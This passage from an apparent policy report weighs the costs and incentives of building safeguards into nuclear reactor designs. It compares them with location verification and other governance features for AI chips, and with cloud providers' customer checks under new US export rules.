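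The rule covers some vendors because it defines an operator to include anyone "planning to set up" a plant. Newcleo intends to build its own reactor in France, so it has to make a declaration, and World Nuclear News described its submission to Euratom as mandatory. The company expects the review to take about two years and is running it alongside French licensing. When a vendor sells a finished standard design to a European utility, the utility, not the vendor, must make the declaration, and by then the vendor may have fixed the layout years earlier.

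The Commission also still has to write new guidance. In a statement to the Council of the EU, it said that guidelines from 2005 would remain in use until it adopted new ones. The regulation that the Commission has just replaced also dates from 2005.

### Britain and the United States

In the United Kingdom, a vendor can ask ONR, the nuclear regulator, to assess a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site. *Regulatory Requirements to support new nuclear build* (Exley, 2024) lists this assessment as voluntary and the later site licensing as formal. ONR tells vendors what it expects on safeguards, among other topics. Canada's nuclear regulator, CNSC, offers a similar pre-licensing review that covers safeguards in all three phases, but vendors don't have to go through it, and its conclusions don't bind the commissioners who issue licences.

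Britain's amended safeguards regulations also add duties for operators that change or repurpose a plant, according to ONR's *New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties* (2026). A draft, the UK government's *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), required operators to send preliminary design information as soon as they decided to change a plant's purpose, type or capacity. After a consultation that drew 13 responses, the government relaxed some of the proposals. It said in its final response that it had tried to minimise requirements on operators, in line with a 2025 review of nuclear regulation. A government trying to cut the burden on the nuclear industry is unlikely to add a duty for vendors whose reactors may never need one.

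The United States still relies on persuasion. At the NRC's workshop, an NNSA official said that combining safety, security and safeguards in design could lower costs and ease export licensing. The prospect of those benefits gives vendors some incentive, but an American vendor that ignores safeguards by design faces no domestic penalty.

### Companies that went ahead

Like Westinghouse, Terrestrial Energy started safeguards work without an order. It is developing the IMSR400, a small reactor with molten salt fuel. *Safeguards-by-Design Approach Implementation into Terrestrial Energy's IMSR400 Design*, by company staff Llambias, Ion and Kuhn, describes how they brought safeguards into basic engineering, together with safety, security and decommissioning, to avoid major, expensive changes later. They then took account of comments from CNSC's optional review and from talks with the IAEA. The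 paper does not report what the work cost or which changes it prevented.

Moltex, which plans a plant in New Brunswick to recycle spent fuel for its own molten salt reactor, has a further reason to adopt safeguards by design. Recycling has been controversial in North America because some methods produce material that could be used in weapons. Gregoire (2023), in *Non-Proliferation and Safeguards by Design Considerations in the WATSS Recycling Process*, argues that wider acceptance depends on strong assurance that the material and technology will stay in peaceful use. Moltex also wants to avoid costly retrofits. It decided to learn the general requirements on its own before talking to the IAEA, because it was not sure early talks would protect its intellectual property.

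Much of what Moltex counts as safeguards by design comes with the process it had already chosen. Its equipment would sit in a sealed cell that nobody can enter, with two airlocks that inspectors could monitor easily. The process also leaves the plutonium mixed with other elements, which would make it less attractive for weapons. Gregoire accepts that safeguards rules hardly take this mixing into account, since the IAEA treats plutonium of almost any quality as usable in a bomb. These features cost Moltex little extra, so they are little evidence of whether a vendor would pay for features it did not otherwise need.

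Terrestrial Energy and Moltex also developed their designs for Canada, where any reactor will come under safeguards and the regulator's design rules already refer to them. Early safeguards work is therefore worthwhile there even if it prevents no delay. The two companies show that vendors will act when the need is certain and the regulator asks about it, but they support the cost-saving argument less than two volunteers in a country without such rules would.

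### A licensing condition

Governments could refuse to license a design unless the vendor has planned for safeguards. Mayhew favours this and quotes IAEA guidance that the most effective option would be to make safeguards a standard part of design and licensing. A licensing condition would apply to every vendor, including those that have never heard of the IAEA, and no company would lose out to a rival that skipped the work.

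The financial case for safeguards by design is good where every plant will need safeguards, but some vendors in a nuclear-weapon State would pay for it and get no benefit. The table applies the earlier invented figures, in which $2 million of early work avoids $40 million of late costs eight years later, to vendors with different chances of selling to a State that requires safeguards.

| Chance that the design will need safeguards | Expected saving today | Gain or loss from compulsory early work |
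|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.4 million | −$1.6 million |
| 10% | $2.2 million | +$0.2 million |
| 30% | $6.5 million | +$4.5 million |
| 100% | $21.6 million | +$19.6 million |

A regulator could exempt vendors that promise to sell only at home, but the promise would be hard to enforce ten years later, and many start-ups don't know where their customers will be.

Deciding what the condition should require is harder. Hockert and Burbank wanted DOE projects to agree on the basic safeguards approach before preliminary design, as a condition of approval to continue. They rated this a high priority but difficult, because the IAEA and the State authority usually began reviewing designs only around the start of construction. If a reactor has no buyer, there is no State with which the IAEA can agree on an approach. A regulator could still require the vendor to consult the IAEA and record how it dealt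 with the advice. Belgium asked something similar of its operator.

Even consultation could do harm if an overstretched IAEA replied slowly. If a vendor that spends $5 million a month had to stop and wait six months for comments, the time that the Commission's inspectors have under the Euratom rule, the wait would cost $30 million. That is as much as the start-up delay that the early work is meant to prevent. The vendor should therefore be free to keep designing while it waits, as Newcleo is doing.

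### A buyer's specification

The buyer of a plant bears most of the cost of adding safeguards late, and it can write safeguards requirements into the bid specification without waiting for a new law. A vendor that wants the order has to respond to them. STUK and FANC recommend that buyers do this, and DOE's safety standard also works through contracts.

In the earlier example, the $2 million of early work paid for itself if it raised the chance of winning one more order by about 2.6 percentage points. A vendor that expects even a few customers to reject bids without safeguards provisions therefore has enough reason to do the work.

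A utility inviting bids for a standard reactor usually gets one whose layout the vendor has already fixed, so its specification mainly influences the next design. A country building its first reactor may also not know what to ask for. An industry standard would help with both problems, because vendors could design to it before they had customers and buyers could cite it. Miller and colleagues report that the industry is interested in standards for combining safety, security and safeguards. DOE's experience suggests that the industry's project managers should help write them.

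### Conditions on public money and export support

Many young reactor companies depend on government grants, often while they can still change the layout. A government could make an early safeguards review a milestone for payment. This would reach vendors in nuclear-weapon States, who have no such duty at home, but would not affect companies that take no public money. It would be fairly cheap to administer because the government already reviews the company's progress. DOE has long enforced standards through its contracts.

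Companies might treat the review as paperwork. If the government requires only a report, they could submit one written by a consultant who has never spoken to the designers. To prevent this, the government could withhold the next payment until the IAEA, or a national laboratory if the IAEA is too busy, has confirmed that the vendor discussed the actual layout.

Export support is a less effective way to encourage adoption. As of 2024, according to Mayhew, no government required safeguards by design before licensing a reactor for export. Such a rule would usually take effect when the vendor already had a customer and a finished design. Vendors would also complain that Russian and Chinese competitors face no such condition, though the complaint is weak on cost, because safeguards provisions will rarely decide a sale if the IAEA's best-case estimate of 0.1% of a plant's capital cost is even roughly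 right. Faster export approval for vendors that have already consulted the IAEA would avoid the complaint and turn the NNSA official's remark into a promise that companies could plan around.

### Subsidy

A government could also pay for the early work, which would deal directly with the split incentive. In the earlier example, a payment of $800,000 was enough to make the vendor roughly indifferent between starting early and waiting. No company would have a reason to lobby against such payments.

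Most reactor designs never reach a customer. Suppose governments paid the full $2 million for each of a hundred designs, and five of them ended up in States that require safeguards. If all five would otherwise have incurred the full late cost of $21.6 million in today's money, the programme would save $108 million and cost $200 million. If governments waited until a design had passed some test of seriousness, such as a formal application to a regulator, and only twenty qualified, the programme would cost $40 million for the same saving. By then, though, the vendor has probably chosen its layout. Some of the money would also go to companies such as Westinghouse that would have done the work anyway.

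Paying the IAEA to answer vendors' questions would avoid part of this waste. A published range of cabinet sizes or power loads is useful to every designer of a light water reactor, even if a particular company fails. For these reactors, such figures and a clause in the buyer's specification are probably enough. A start-up with a molten-fuel design and no customer needs both funding for the work and a requirement to do it, which a grant with a safeguards milestone provides.

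## Chipmakers and governance features built into AI chips

Legislators and researchers want the companies that design AI chips to help enforce export controls by adding built-in governance features, functions that let someone verify or limit how people use a chip. The request is much like the one the IAEA makes of reactor vendors. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and smugglers have repeatedly got around the rules. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated from the schemes that investigators happened to find.

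### What the proposed features do

Location verification checks that a chip is roughly where its buyer said it would be. The leading method times the chip's reply to a signal, or "ping", from a server at a known place, called a landmark. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km in total, so the chip is within 600 km of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed it up. GPS would be more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

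In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared this method with alternatives including video inspections and inventory software. They assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only pings and physical inspections passed. Pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart.

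In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about itself, such as its identity and the firmware (low-level software) it is running, and someone elsewhere checks the signature. Pings depend on this because, without a signature, any computer near the landmark could answer in the chip's place.

A usage licence is a digital permit that a chip needs to run, or to run at full speed. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to introduce a bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. The system would check the licence before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. The issuer could also refuse to renew a licence, so this feature limits what the owner can do, whereas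 location verification only reports where the chip is.

Tamper evidence shows that someone has opened or altered a device, as an IAEA seal does. One approach relies on tiny physical differences between devices that are supposed to be identical. *Measurement Research Could Help Devices Tell You If They've Been Tampered With* (Horansky, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes using radio signals as a fingerprint so that buyers can avoid substandard devices. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel used fingerprints to recognise individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, and picking one chip out of several hundred thousand is much harder.

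### Which chips firmware can reach

The cost of adding a governance feature late depends on whether a firmware update can deliver it, which is mostly true of location verification. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chip sales, would only have to issue an update, because the communication hardware is already on the chip.

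But the chip also needs circuitry to sign its replies. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, so the H200, one generation older than Blackwell, lacks support. The table shows what each feature would involve.

| Feature | Chips already sold | Chips still in design |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification by ping | Firmware update, if the chip can already sign its replies | The same firmware, loaded before sale |
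| Remote attestation | Only on chips built with a protected key | Protected key and signing circuits |
| Usage licence | Firmware, which a determined owner might remove | Circuits that will not run without a permit |
| Tamper evidence | Fingerprints, or seals on the server | Sensors or a sealed package around the chip |

A governance feature that runs in software can therefore be added to an existing chip by download. To get a feature that needs new circuitry, the owner would have to buy a new chip, because nobody can add a circuit to a finished one the way builders can cut into a nuclear plant's concrete. In practice, the old chip goes without the feature for the rest of its life, as the Tokai reprocessing plant went without its automatic sampling system.

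Firmware also works only if the chip's owner installs it. Smugglers won't, though a chip that never answers gives officials a reason to ask questions. Keys are a weaker point because, as Tee and Happel warn, someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A computer near the landmark could then use the copied key to answer on behalf of a chip in another country. They propose replacing the key with a fingerprint because it is harder to copy.

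### Cost, time and lost speed

The lowest published cost estimate comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. It estimates that a software-only system based on reply times would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer also reports a cost of under $1 million for the firmware update, but its sources are colleagues of an advocate of the method, so this is probably the same estimate.

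A cost of $1 million spread over 100,000 chips is $10 a chip. If a chip sells for $30,000 (an invented round figure), that is about 0.03% of its price. This is a smaller share than the IAEA's best case for safeguards at a reactor, which is 0.1% of capital cost. Neither figure covers the full cost. Someone also has to keep a register of where every chip should be, follow up alarms and send inspectors, and the $1 million can hardly cover much of that.

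CSET is less optimistic and calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with varying assumptions and compared how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not outperform pings in any scenario. This is strong support, for a simulation, for choosing pings over inspections, but pings might still not be worth buying. CSET thinks the shortcomings of location verification have had too little attention.

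Estimates of lost performance are harder to find. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* says only that designers must weigh the precision they need against power, performance and cost. Sending an occasional signed reply should take a negligible share of a GPU's time, but checking every calculation could take much more, so an estimate for one feature would be little help in estimating the other.

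The best guide to timing is a bill before Congress that would give industry a year to secure exported chips with existing techniques. New hardware would take longer, because a chip's design is fixed well before the first one is made.

### Nvidia's objections and the replies

Nvidia's public position was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The worry is that any remote function in a chip gives hackers something to attack, and that customers will suspect the US government of using it to spy on them or shut them down.

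CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the main bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". But the passage it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing. A maker could still add such a mechanism, and Foster's licences would come close to being one. Supporters have a stronger case on spying, because a timing check reveals only a rough location and, according to Transformer, does not expose the data on the chip.

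The security objection has some merit, since a flaw in firmware that runs on every Nvidia GPU would be valuable to an attacker. But Nvidia has said that its GPUs can already gather the telemetry (operating data) such a check would use, so the check probably adds little risk. A usage licence would add much more, because an attacker who got control of the licensing system could stop the chips from working.

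Industry also doubted that the technology was ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that in technical discussions Nvidia's own staff responded along the lines of "yeah, of course we can do this". This rests on Foster's word, because the staff put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. Foster cosponsors the bill, but what Nvidia has since announced makes his account easy to believe.

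The objection backed by the most money is that chipmakers would lose sales. In Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025), John Villasenor, who teaches engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, said that compulsory tracking could backfire if the aim is to preserve American supremacy in AI. A data centre in the Gulf choosing between a tracked American chip and an untracked Chinese one might buy the Chinese one. How many would do so depends on how good the Chinese chips are, and nobody has published a convincing estimate. Verification could also increase sales if it made US officials willing to approve ones they would otherwise refuse.

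Nvidia used to question the need for governance features in AI chips. In 2025, according to Marketplace, it played down smuggling and said building big data centres out of stolen chips was not technically or economically feasible. Its chief executive no longer takes that position.

### The software Nvidia already offers

Nvidia introduced a location tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. Customers use it to monitor their GPUs and, if they want, to show where the chips are. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that it is free. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that buy GPUs in bulk and rent them out) outside the United States. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control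 agency. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs and that the company would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

That is less than a quarter of the chips smugglers may have moved in two years, and the covered chips belong to customers who agreed to take part. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia gave no start date, list of chip models or penalty for operators that refuse. The rule as announced does not cover large foreign cloud companies that are not neoclouds, or firms that buy chips for their own use.

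Still, this is more than reactor vendors have done. None has made IAEA-ready equipment a condition of sale. Nvidia could introduce its feature through a press release because it costs customers nothing to install and the company controls the supply of chips they badly want.

### Congress and Huang's testimony

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* summarises that version, high-performance AI chips would need "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026, which Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes at length. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the quoted deadlines are clear enough:

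1. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require exported chips to have a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has diverted them. The 2025 version allowed 180 days.
2. Within the same year, it must write a rule for reporting to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's location or when there is evidence of tampering.
3. Within two years, it must assess whether stronger mechanisms are worthwhile.
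4. It then has up to two more years to require them, if it wants to. The earlier text said "shall" where this one says "may".

Commerce may choose among several kinds of mechanism, including pings and periodic audits at the customer's site. The audits matter for data centres with no internet connection. The first deadline covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, so it will lead to firmware and inspections. Any requirement for new circuits would come at the fourth step, which could be as late as the end of 2030.

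The Act now looks likely to pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Lawmakers moved in July to attach three chip measures to the bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. The final text was due within days.

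*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the other two measures. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. Neither would require chipmakers to build any feature into their chips. The Overwatch Act also covers Chinese firms that rent chips remotely. Location checks cannot solve that problem because they show where a chip is, not who is using it.

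Scott gave his approval shortly before opening a hearing at which Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was the only witness. Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards, and he blamed a global supply chain with many tiers (Cirrone, 2026, *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*). His explanation has some merit. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity for smugglers.

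The senators were more interested in Nvidia's motives. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of boosting profits at the expense of national security. In his opening statement, Scott asked whether companies could hold such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Jim Banks, the Republican behind the Overwatch Act, said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill of his and now claimed to support the new one. Huang did not recall the comment Banks meant. In its 30 November statement, Nvidia said it had confidence in Congress to set appropriate limits on exports, but it did not endorse the Chip Security Act by name.

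### The cost-saving argument applied to chips

The argument that vendors will adopt safeguards voluntarily to save money depends on early work being cheaper than a retrofit, which is not true of location software. Suppose the software costs $1 million whether Nvidia writes it now or in three years. At an 8% discount rate, $1 million in three years is worth about $0.8 million today, so waiting is cheaper even if the requirement is certain to come. Because the retrofit is so cheap, however, vendors have little reason to resist a requirement, which helps regulators.

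With hardware, a requirement that arrives after the design is fixed can stop sales. In an invented example, including protected circuits in a new generation of chips costs $30 million. Without them, the maker has to halt exports for three months, two years from now, and loses $500 million of profit a month.

- The loss would be $1.5 billion, or about $1.3 billion in today's money.
- The early work therefore pays if the chance of such a requirement is above about 2.3%.

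This result assumes that the rule takes effect with little notice. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department could give up to two years' notice of a hardware requirement, and a chipmaker that releases a new generation about every year could add the circuits to the next one without losing sales. Longer notice weakens the financial case for starting early.

Until this year, it was doubtful that a requirement was coming (the second premise). In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove the earlier measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. A reactor vendor cannot change Indonesia's duty to accept inspectors, but a chipmaker can make a requirement less likely by fighting it, and $5 million of lobbying is a modest expense if the alternative is lost sales. A requirement for exported chips is now likely, because three measures are about to be added to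 a bill that always passes. The Act does not cover chips sold within the United States. That distinction matters less for chips than for reactors, because software costs the same to write whether it runs on one chip or a million, whereas Westinghouse has to pay for Polish safeguards provisions in every plant that includes them.

The third premise holds up worst, because the US government gains from a verified chip while the maker pays for the feature and takes the commercial risk. Reactor vendors face the same split incentive, but they never lose an order because inspections work well. A chipmaker may lose sales if smuggling is stopped, since it has already sold every smuggled chip, whether or not it knew where the chip would end up. At the invented price of $30,000, the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips brought in $13.5 billion. If Nvidia could have sold them all to someone else, stopping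 the smugglers would have cost it nothing. If it could not, a feature that worked would have reduced its sales, and the vendor's share of the saving (s in the earlier test) would be negative.

Nvidia gains protection from worse outcomes, such as a sales ban, a prosecution or another hearing like the one in December. It announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement for neoclouds three days before Huang testified. The timing does not prove why Nvidia acted, but political pressure explains the requirement better than any saving on retrofits.

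The fourth premise, that the requirements are known in time, is easier to meet for chipmakers than for nuclear vendors. The bill specifies what a mechanism must achieve and leaves the method to Commerce, and CSET recommends letting companies choose at first, so that industry can test the options before BIS mandates any of them. This is close to what designers asked for at the IAEA's 2008 workshop. A chipmaker can also test its software on real chips within a month, whereas Westinghouse has to wait for its project in Poland. The requirements for stronger mechanisms are still uncertain. If Commerce takes the full four years, about four generations of chips will reach customers before chipmakers learn which circuits are required.

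Disclosure, the subject of the fifth premise, is also a smaller problem for chipmakers than for nuclear vendors. To check a chip's location, the verifier needs the chip's identity, a way to check its signature and its intended location, none of which reveals how the chip works. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen want a single body to know every chip's intended location, even after several resales, and a certified third party to run the servers so that no one with a stake in the result operates them. The sensitive information is the customer list, which Nvidia would be reluctant to give an outsider, but it reveals much less than the drawings of an unpatented reactor. Usage licences might require more disclosure, since a government that relied on them would want someone to examine the circuits.

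| Premise | Location software | New security hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Early work is cheaper than a retrofit | No, about the same | Yes, if the requirement comes suddenly |
| The requirement will apply | Likely for exports | Uncertain, possibly by 2030 |
| The maker gets the saving | No | No |
| Requirements are known in time | Mostly | Not yet |
| Disclosure is safe | Yes, apart from customer data | Depends on how much outsiders must examine |

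### How far the comparison with reactors holds

Few people who write about chips draw the nuclear comparison in detail. Rehman uses it to criticise the Chip Security Act's "periodic" audits. A data centre that knows when the auditors are coming can move its smuggled chips out first, and Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors make unannounced or short-notice visits to prevent this kind of evasion. The criticism is sound, although Commerce could still order surprise visits under the "periodic" wording.

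Nvidia has rejected the premise behind such comparisons. CAIS Action Fund quotes it as saying that commercial chip sales threaten national security no more than sales of jetliners and pickup trucks, which governments leave uncontrolled. That is fair for a single chip but less convincing for a few hundred thousand chips in one place, just as a few grams of plutonium matter little but 8 kilograms matter a great deal.

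The large number of chips makes an inspector's job easier in one respect. If the 450,000 smuggled chips amount to one or two leading supercomputers, a verifier can miss hundreds of chips without missing anything strategic. Feldgoise describes the aim of enforcement as disrupting large smuggling rings, and considers stopping all smuggling impossible. But chips, unlike reactors, are moved from place to place. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timing checks reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, because the chips are switched off. It suggests using the checks as a first alarm and following up with video or site visits.

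The largest difference is legal. Safeguards agreements oblige countries to accept inspection of their nuclear material, but no treaty does the same for chips. A chip buyer in Malaysia would answer to an American export rule, which Congress can tighten or repeal and which does not cover chips from other countries. Compliance with a treaty on AI might at least be possible to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that states could verify some possible agreements with existing hardware, although others would need major investment.

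Market concentration helps chip regulators. The IAEA has to deal with dozens of small reactor designs, whereas chip regulators can solve most of their problem by persuading or compelling Nvidia. But Nvidia's dominance also made it a formidable opponent of regulation in 2025, and it means the quality of voluntary governance features depends on one company's judgement.

Short product cycles limit the damage from mistakes, since a badly designed security circuit lasts only until customers replace their chips, whereas a reactor's owner may live with a badly placed camera for 50 years. Short cycles also make delay harmful, because the chips that companies sell while Commerce carries out its assessment will be doing most of the computing when it ends. The bill allows Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, which could reduce that harm immediately. Rehman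 argues that this should be compulsory because such records would help to verify a future treaty. Keeping them requires no change to the chips, but the records would be hard to reconstruct years later, after the chips have changed hands.

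## Cloud providers and checks on customers

A location check can show that a chip is in a Malaysian data centre, but not that a company in Shenzhen is renting it. The cloud provider, which rents out the computers over the internet, is more likely to know, because it signs up the customer and sends the bill. Governments have therefore asked providers to build governance features into the service: identity checks on customers, records of large training runs (the computing jobs that produce AI models), reports to government, and a way to cut off a user.

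### What providers already do

Cloud providers do much of this checking for their own reasons. They need to get paid, and criminals use stolen cards to rent computers. American companies must also avoid dealing with anyone on the US sanctions lists.

| Feature | What providers already do | What governance would add |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Take names and payment details, and screen names against sanctions lists | Finding out who owns the customer and who else uses its account |
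| Records of training runs | Meter chips and hours for billing | Finding out what the computing was for |
| Reports to government | Answer court orders and report payments blocked under sanctions | Regular reports that nobody has specifically requested |
| Cutting off a user | Suspend accounts for fraud or unpaid bills | Suspending a customer that pays on time |

Billing checks show who is paying but not always who controls the payer. A company registered in Singapore with a Singapore bank account will pass them even if its parent company is in Shenzhen. Metering also doesn't show what customers use the chips for. A customer that rents 1,000 chips for a month uses 720,000 chip-hours whether it trains one large model or answers questions from millions of chatbot users.

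The tools therefore exist, and the added cost is mostly the staff time to trace who owns each customer and ask what it will use the service for. A provider can do both cheaply when a customer signs up, but doing them later is harder because the provider has to go back to thousands of customers whose contracts may not oblige them to answer.

### The customer identification proposal of 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed identification rules for American companies that rent out basic computing power and storage. The rules would have required these providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and keep their contact details, payment sources and IP addresses. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks, and the department could have ordered providers to restrict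 accounts. In practice, a provider would have had to check all its customers to find out which were foreign.

Industry objected to the cost, the intrusion on privacy and the risk of losing foreign customers to providers in other countries. The trade group i2Coalition (2024), which represents cloud and web hosting companies, told the department that most of its members were small or medium-sized businesses operating globally. Compliance tends to take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue because much of the cost is fixed. A programme costing $200,000 a year (an invented figure) would take 0.02% of the revenue of a provider with sales of $1 billion, but 4% for one with sales of $5 million.

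The proposal was still not final in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the reports on training runs. The identification rules rested on an older order, which Trump signed at the end of his first term. When the department restricted remote access in November 2026, it used export licensing instead.

### How renting a chip came under export control

For years a Chinese company could legally rent a chip abroad that it could not import, because US export control rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. BIS, the agency that administers those rules, advised this in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

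The Bureau of Industry and Security began to ask about remote users in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a licence for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. In return, exporters had to identify their customers' remote users in certain countries, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Another firm, Gibson Dunn (2026), noted that the easier rules covered only chips going to China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted the same chips for a data centre elsewhere still faced a presumption of denial.

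That month the House of Representatives also passed a bill to let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate remote access directly, though it had not become law when Gibson Dunn wrote. In guidance issued on 31 May, BIS (2026) confirmed that sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad needed licences, but said that bona fide data centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop.

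The current rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November. The Commerce Department issued it without prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, rather than BIS, according to the BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had not seen this before (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Providers can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule already binds them.

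### Who must comply

The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, more than 20 countries in all. A company counts if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of them. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking.

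These duties fall on several parties:

- Chipmakers and resellers must investigate who will use the chips, including any indirect Chinese ownership, and apply for a licence if one is needed.
- A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies on this scale after it has bought its chips needs a licence for the change.
- A data centre that was already doing so before the rule must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
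- Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence for advanced chips even if they have no Chinese customers. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from this last requirement if the seller files reports.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so roughly 760 H200s reach the threshold. At the invented price of $30,000 a chip used earlier, they would cost $23 million. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers the threshold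 low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

The rule is less clear about whose use counts towards the total. Its background section refers to computing power for "an entity", but its summary refers to "companies". If all Chinese customers count together, a hundred start-ups renting eight H200s each would take a data centre over the limit, and the provider would have to trace the owners of small customers as well as large ones. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how use is added up among the key issues for comment.

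The rule treats data centres that share work over a network as one, which is the closest it comes to a design requirement. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. An operator still planning its network can do this at little cost, but one that has already connected its machines may have to rebuild connections and move customers.

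### What compliance costs

Checking customers costs a provider much less than losing a large one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider spends $500 tracing the ownership of each of its 1,000 business customers, or $500,000 in total. It also rents 10,000 H200s to one Chinese company at $2 an hour each, which brings in about $175 million a year. If the chips stand idle for three months while the provider waits for a licence or looks for another customer, it loses about $44 million, nearly 90 times the cost of the checks. Delay is the largest cost, as in the reactor examples.

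The first reported losses fit this pattern. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for data centres serving Chinese technology companies, faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders within days of the rule. Nobody had reported a cancelled deal. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings fell by as much as 19% intraday on 17 November, though a one-day fall reflects investors' fears more than costs.

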